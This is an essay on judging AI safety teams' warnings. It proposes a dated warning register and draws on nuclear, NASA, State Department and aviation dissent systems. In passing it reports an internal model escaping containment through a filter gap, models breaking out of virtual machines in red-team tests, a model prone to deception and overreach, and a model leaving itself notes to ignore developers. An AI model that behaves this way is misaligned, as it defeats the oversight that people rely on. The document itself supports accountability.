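On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task.

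These reasons are about the model itself, so the assessors' findings probably prompted the decision. The incidents of that summer may also have made that decision easier. OpenAI had paused training eight days earlier, and its president was due at the White House the next day for a meeting about AI. In April 2025 the company had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. This time the assessors had test scores instead of a vague feeling, but OpenAI also had much more reason to worry, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

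OpenAI probably gave up something valuable by holding the model back, because Jain said it had also become more persistent at completing tasks, which customers want. This weakens the possible objection that OpenAI was simply dropping a product customers wouldn't want because it was deceptive.

Reporters disagree about whether OpenAI delayed the model or scrapped it. The difference matters because engineers can test a delayed model before and after they repair it. Test results for a scrapped model may never come out, because companies normally publish a system card only when they release a model. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

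OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's earlier pause, in August, to both the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It is unclear whether either cause alone would have been enough. But the assessors' finding led directly to one measure. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, not just in training and tests.

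TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, and that the kill switch failed. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October. Whoever reported the escape did useful work, but they were reporting something that had already happened, not warning of it.

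OpenAI still deserves some credit for treating the escape as a near miss. In June its staff had let a test continue after an alarm, but in September the company stopped its most important work for 11 days.

OpenAI also set its strongest models to attack the new training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the models found ways to break out of isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. If engineers closed these gaps before a model in training could use them, these findings are better examples of warnings that worked than the pause was.

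### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

People still disagree about what OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 shows. Supporters say it gave researchers nine months to study misuse and develop ways to detect machine-written text. Critics thought from the beginning that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, and no flood of fake news followed.

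Others think OpenAI was right, but too early. People did use later models to produce spam and propaganda, and in May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its models. Even then, OpenAI didn't think its models had made the operations' audiences much larger.

This case is easier to judge than a cancellation because the delay ended in November 2019. If the delay had been preventing widespread misuse, that misuse should have appeared soon afterward. It didn't, so the delay probably prevented very little, unless the extra time to prepare made the difference. OpenAI seems to have correctly identified a kind of harm but overestimated how soon it would come. Since its warning had no date or probability, both its supporters and its critics can claim to have been right.

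### Warnings that leave no public trace

Some of the most effective warnings never become public. A designer who knows the safety team will object to a feature may leave it out, so nobody needs to write a warning. A team with this much influence would send fewer warnings over time and could look less useful to anyone counting them. Executives may also drop a launch they never announced. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled it.

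Companies choose which of their successes to publish, and they benefit from looking careful. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the government testing on the same day. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and ahead of a possible stock market listing, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A company can even look cautious without changing its plans, by accepting advice against an early version that it never intended to release.

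People mostly hear about overruled warnings after harm has occurred, but the public record of warnings that worked is skewed the opposite way, mostly toward stories that flatter the company. Details that a company would rather not have published therefore deserve more weight. For example, Anthropic's admission that it lost a dataset is more convincing than Jain's assurance that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar".

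## What records would let outsiders judge a safety team fairly?

A warning register is a dated record, kept by the company, of a safety team's warnings, the replies to them and what followed, so that people can judge both sides later. It would give outsiders a fairer sample of warnings than company announcements and news stories do.

### One entry, from warning to review

The biologist's warning about the 1 June release could look like this:

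| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Date | 28 May |
| Predicted harm | A biological attack that injures at least ten people and that a government publicly links to the model |
| Probability | 5%, if the company releases the model without the fix |
| Period | One year from release |
| Recommended action | Delay the release by a month, at a cost of about $20 million |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, by name |
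| Written reply | 30 May: "I put the risk at 1%, because few people could finish the later steps. We release on schedule, and an outside laboratory repeats the test. If the model succeeds in more than ten of 20 attempts, we install the fix at once." |
| Review dates | 1 September, and a year after release |

On 20 June the outside laboratory reports that the model corrected the procedure in 13 of 20 attempts. That should trigger the fix, but the engineers are busy with the next model. They don't install the fix until 15 August, and nobody hears of an attack.

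A reviewer who opens the entry on 1 September can see that the biologist's finding was sound, because another laboratory got almost the same result. The decision to release was defensible, since the chief executive gave a reason and named a result that would change the decision. But the company then took eight weeks to do what the chief executive had promised to do at once, although the fix no longer required delaying a release. At the biologist's estimate of 5% a year, the risk over those eight weeks was about 0.8%, or $7.7 million of expected damage.

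When the year is up, the reviewer shouldn't mark the biologist's forecast as a false alarm, because it was about a model without the fix, and that model was available for only 11 weeks.

Staff should add corrections as new dated lines and never edit old ones, and an outside body should get a copy of the records every month. A record naming the decision-maker would have prevented the argument over who decided not to call the police about Van Rootselaar. The team should also make a short entry for each release it clears, because otherwise nobody can count the problems it missed or the times it was right not to warn.

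A register could help people inside the company too. If the OpenAI team that noticed an agent using a message board in May 2026 had recorded this in a register, the leaders who dealt with the trouble in early July could have found the entry with a simple search.

### Which warnings should reviewers read?

Suppose a team sends 100 warnings in a year, and executives act on 70 and overrule 30. Reviewers who read only the overruled warnings can't tell whether the executives ignore good warnings or the team sends bad ones. Reviewers should draw 15 at random from each group and grade the reasoning in each warning.

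Say they find that nine of the 15 heeded warnings were well founded, and 12 of the 15 overruled ones. The best estimate for the whole year is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%

The gap between the groups matters more than the total because it suggests that executives were overruling the better warnings. But with only 15 warnings in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. Reviewers should also read any warning that came before a serious harm, but leave it out of the averages unless it was in the random sample.

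Half of the reviewers should get files that stop at the decision. If reviewers who know that harm followed grade the executives much more harshly than those who don't, most of the difference is probably outcome bias.

Reviewers of a famous case will already know its outcome. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which people showed less hindsight bias after explaining how the opposite outcome could have happened. Before grading anyone, reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could write an account of how the same tests might have ended harmlessly.

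### How other organisations handle dissent

An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagrees with the agency about safety can file a differing professional opinion. A three-person panel that includes one member from a list the engineer proposes examines it. A senior official then answers in writing, and the engineer can appeal. The agency can publish the file if the engineer wants it to.

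In 2013 Michael Peck, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The NRC rejected his view and then his appeal, and published the file in 2014. Outsiders can use the file to compare his argument with the agency's answer, whether or not an earthquake ever happens.

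The process can also be very slow. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns about cracked steam generator tubes in the early 1990s, but it took until 2001 for an advisory committee to find that some of them had merit. In an internal study in 2018, some employees who had used the NRC's channels said they had suffered for it.

NASA built its formal dissent process after the loss of Columbia. The dissenter and the manager write down which facts they agree on and where they differ, then take the question to the next level of management, if necessary up to the head of the agency. In June 2006, while NASA was still developing this process, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded their view that the shuttle Discovery shouldn't launch until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank that could shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery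 flew safely in July.

That safe flight didn't prove the two officials wrong. But Griffin's decision to overrule them meets most of the conditions for a defensible one, because he had heard their objection directly and explained his answer in public. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue, so he was mainly risking the vehicle. The officials accepted that reasoning and didn't appeal.

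The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971. Diplomats use it to send objections to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, which must normally give them a substantive reply within 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation, but in the channel's first year the Nixon administration removed Archer Blood as consul general in Dacca after he protested against its silence about killings by the Pakistani army.

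In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. It fell on 15 August. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had read and answered the message, but he at first refused to give it to Congress because he thought publicity would make staff less candid. In 2023 he let lawmakers read it in private with the names removed. AI companies could let outsiders read their safety teams' warnings on the same terms.

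Aviation has the most heavily used system for confidentially reporting near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such near misses to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

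People have sent more than two million reports, and NASA's analysts use them to alert regulators and manufacturers. Nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. The system is a good model for collecting reports of near misses, but it can't help anyone judge an individual's warnings, because nobody can connect a report to its author.

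### Tests that rival camps agree on

Even with a complete register, people can disagree about what an outcome means. Tetlock and Mellers propose that opposing camps agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. They borrow the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called it adversarial collaboration.

Their example is a dispute about China. One camp thinks China wants to expand and that the United States should arm its neighbours. The other thinks China is mainly defensive and that arming its neighbours would provoke it. Either camp can explain away almost anything China does, so each has to say beforehand what it expects and how far its confidence should fall if that prediction is wrong. If the Chinese navy claims islands more aggressively than the second camp predicted, that camp might have to lower its confidence from 90% to 75%. This would cut its odds from 9:1 to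 3:1, which is right if such behaviour is three times as likely under the rival theory.

An AI company could do this before a release. Suppose the safety team thinks 60% of people with basic training could complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and the product team thinks only 20% could. They agree to test 20 people. If nine succeed, that result is 9.6 times as likely under the safety team's estimate:

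(0.6/0.2)⁹ × (0.4/0.8)¹¹ = 9.6

If the lower and higher figures were the only two possibilities, a product manager who was 90% sure of the lower figure should now be only 48% sure. If six had succeeded, a safety team that was 90% sure of the higher figure would have had to drop to 29%.

People can agree on which tests matter and still disagree about the risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved the other much. The worried group's median was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. But they found questions whose answers would change some minds sooner, such as whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

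Tetlock and Mellers admit that such collaborations are hard to arrange even among psychologists. They also acknowledge that an agency might not want to go first, because it could lose respect by revealing its mistakes, its forecasts could prove less accurate than a prediction market's, and the critics it invites in could often win. An AI company has the same reasons to hesitate, but regulators could remove some of them by requiring every large company to take part.

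### What AI companies record now

OpenAI began publishing cases of model misbehaviour on a schedule in September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

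The company published six reports that day. In one, an unreleased model had written summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore developers' messages. The earliest incident was from October 2025, nearly a year before, so the deadlines will help only if somebody notices and flags a case.

OpenAI told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. But the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code already requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that America's transparency laws wouldn't have covered the events that led to OpenAI's new framework.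 He thinks voluntary disclosure has its limits and wants broader laws.

The new process records what models did but not what staff predicted. OpenAI could partly fix this by noting in each report whether anyone had warned of the problem, when, and what reply they received.

OpenAI's safety cases come closer to a register, because whoever writes one has to argue in advance that a risk is low enough. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it still describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

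Other industries have learned that a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed the hazard because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. OpenAI should therefore attach the best internal objection to each safety case, along with the answer to it.

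A natural time to make register entries would be at the reviews OpenAI set out in November, before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI already has some of the numbers, as its governance framework states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If assessors and executives each recorded their own estimates at every review, outsiders could later check whose estimates were closer on the questions with clear answers.

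Anthropic's Risk Reports and the outside reviews of them contain the company's conclusions about risk and some criticism of the evidence. Neither these documents nor the ones OpenAI has published include a regular count of how many warnings staff sent and how many of those warnings executives overruled.

### Would the register end up in court?

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents through discovery. The families and governments suing OpenAI could demand a register of warnings the company had received, so its lawyers may tell staff not to write warnings down.

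General Motors is a good example of how much damage that can do. For years the company failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which its compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. A 2008 presentation told employees to avoid words like "defect" in their reports. In 2014 Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any.

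The lawyers' caution didn't keep GM out of court, and it probably made the fault harder to find. A missing record doesn't protect an AI company much either, because former employees can testify and journalists can obtain emails. An executive who gave a good reason for overruling a warning will want a dated record of that reason.

American courts have mostly refused to protect companies' self-criticism from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California declined to shield routine safety reviews, partly because companies have many reasons to carry them out even without that protection. Legislators have made some exceptions. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports can't be used as evidence in a suit for damages, and a 2005 law protects reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations.

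A similar law for AI should protect the reviewers' later grades and discussions but leave the original warnings and replies available to courts. If it protected those too, executives could keep a damaging memo out of court by filing it in the register.

### Needless warnings and trade secrets

If a company rewards staff for the number of warnings they send, they will send more. Such a company would pay Team A more than three times as much as Team B, although both are equally good at recognising dangerous releases. Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company Heinz gave managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services they hadn't yet received, which made reported earnings grow steadily but cost the company money.

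Reviewers should grade a random sample of the team's assessments, including those of releases it cleared, instead of counting its warnings. The company could also limit how many warnings each team may send straight to the chief executive every quarter, with an exception for emergencies. That would force teams to decide which dangers matter most and leave the chief executive time to write proper replies.

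Secrecy is a harder problem, because an entry about a biological procedure could help an attacker and one about an unreleased model could help a competitor. But the public doesn't need to read every entry. Cleared reviewers could read the full text, while the company publishes how many warnings it received, how many it acted on and how the reviewers graded the sample. American intelligence agencies accepted a similar arrangement when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read classified files and publicly contradicted officials about the phone records.

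This works only if the company doesn't choose what the reviewers see. OpenAI's embedded assessors are a promising start, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Outside reviewers should at least be able to draw their own random sample from the register and talk to the people who wrote the entries without a manager present.

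### Can staff warn without losing their jobs?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a superior or colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

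Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so someone who warned about a single violent ChatGPT user would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

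The EU's rules are broader. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and an employer that punishes one of them must prove it had another reason. People can also go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. Because the directive covers only breaches of law, an assessor who thinks a lawful release is unwise may have no protection. It is also unclear how much the directive would help someone employed in San Francisco.

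OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and explicitly covers safety concerns. A dispute that autumn tested staff's trust in such promises.

Around 1 October OpenAI fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

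In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about whether anyone could monitor the company's Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and hadn't removed that access when she asked.

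Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an earlier dispute in 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking (Fortune, 2024).

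Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets or read private email, even if they work on safety, and it may have evidence that it can't publish. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid being dismissed too, so even a justified dismissal could make them afraid to speak up. If Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not help him, because METR isn't one of the recipients the law lists.

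OpenAI could let an independent reviewer read the investigation and check whether the company had treated similar breaches as severely when committed by employees who hadn't raised safety concerns. The researchers also feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to end the work with METR. That hasn't happened, since OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November.

A register would give an assessor some protection in a dispute like this. An entry made before the dismissal, with a copy kept outside the company, would prove that the assessor gave the warning and that a particular executive knew about it. The register would also protect executives from former employees who falsely claim to have sent a warning.
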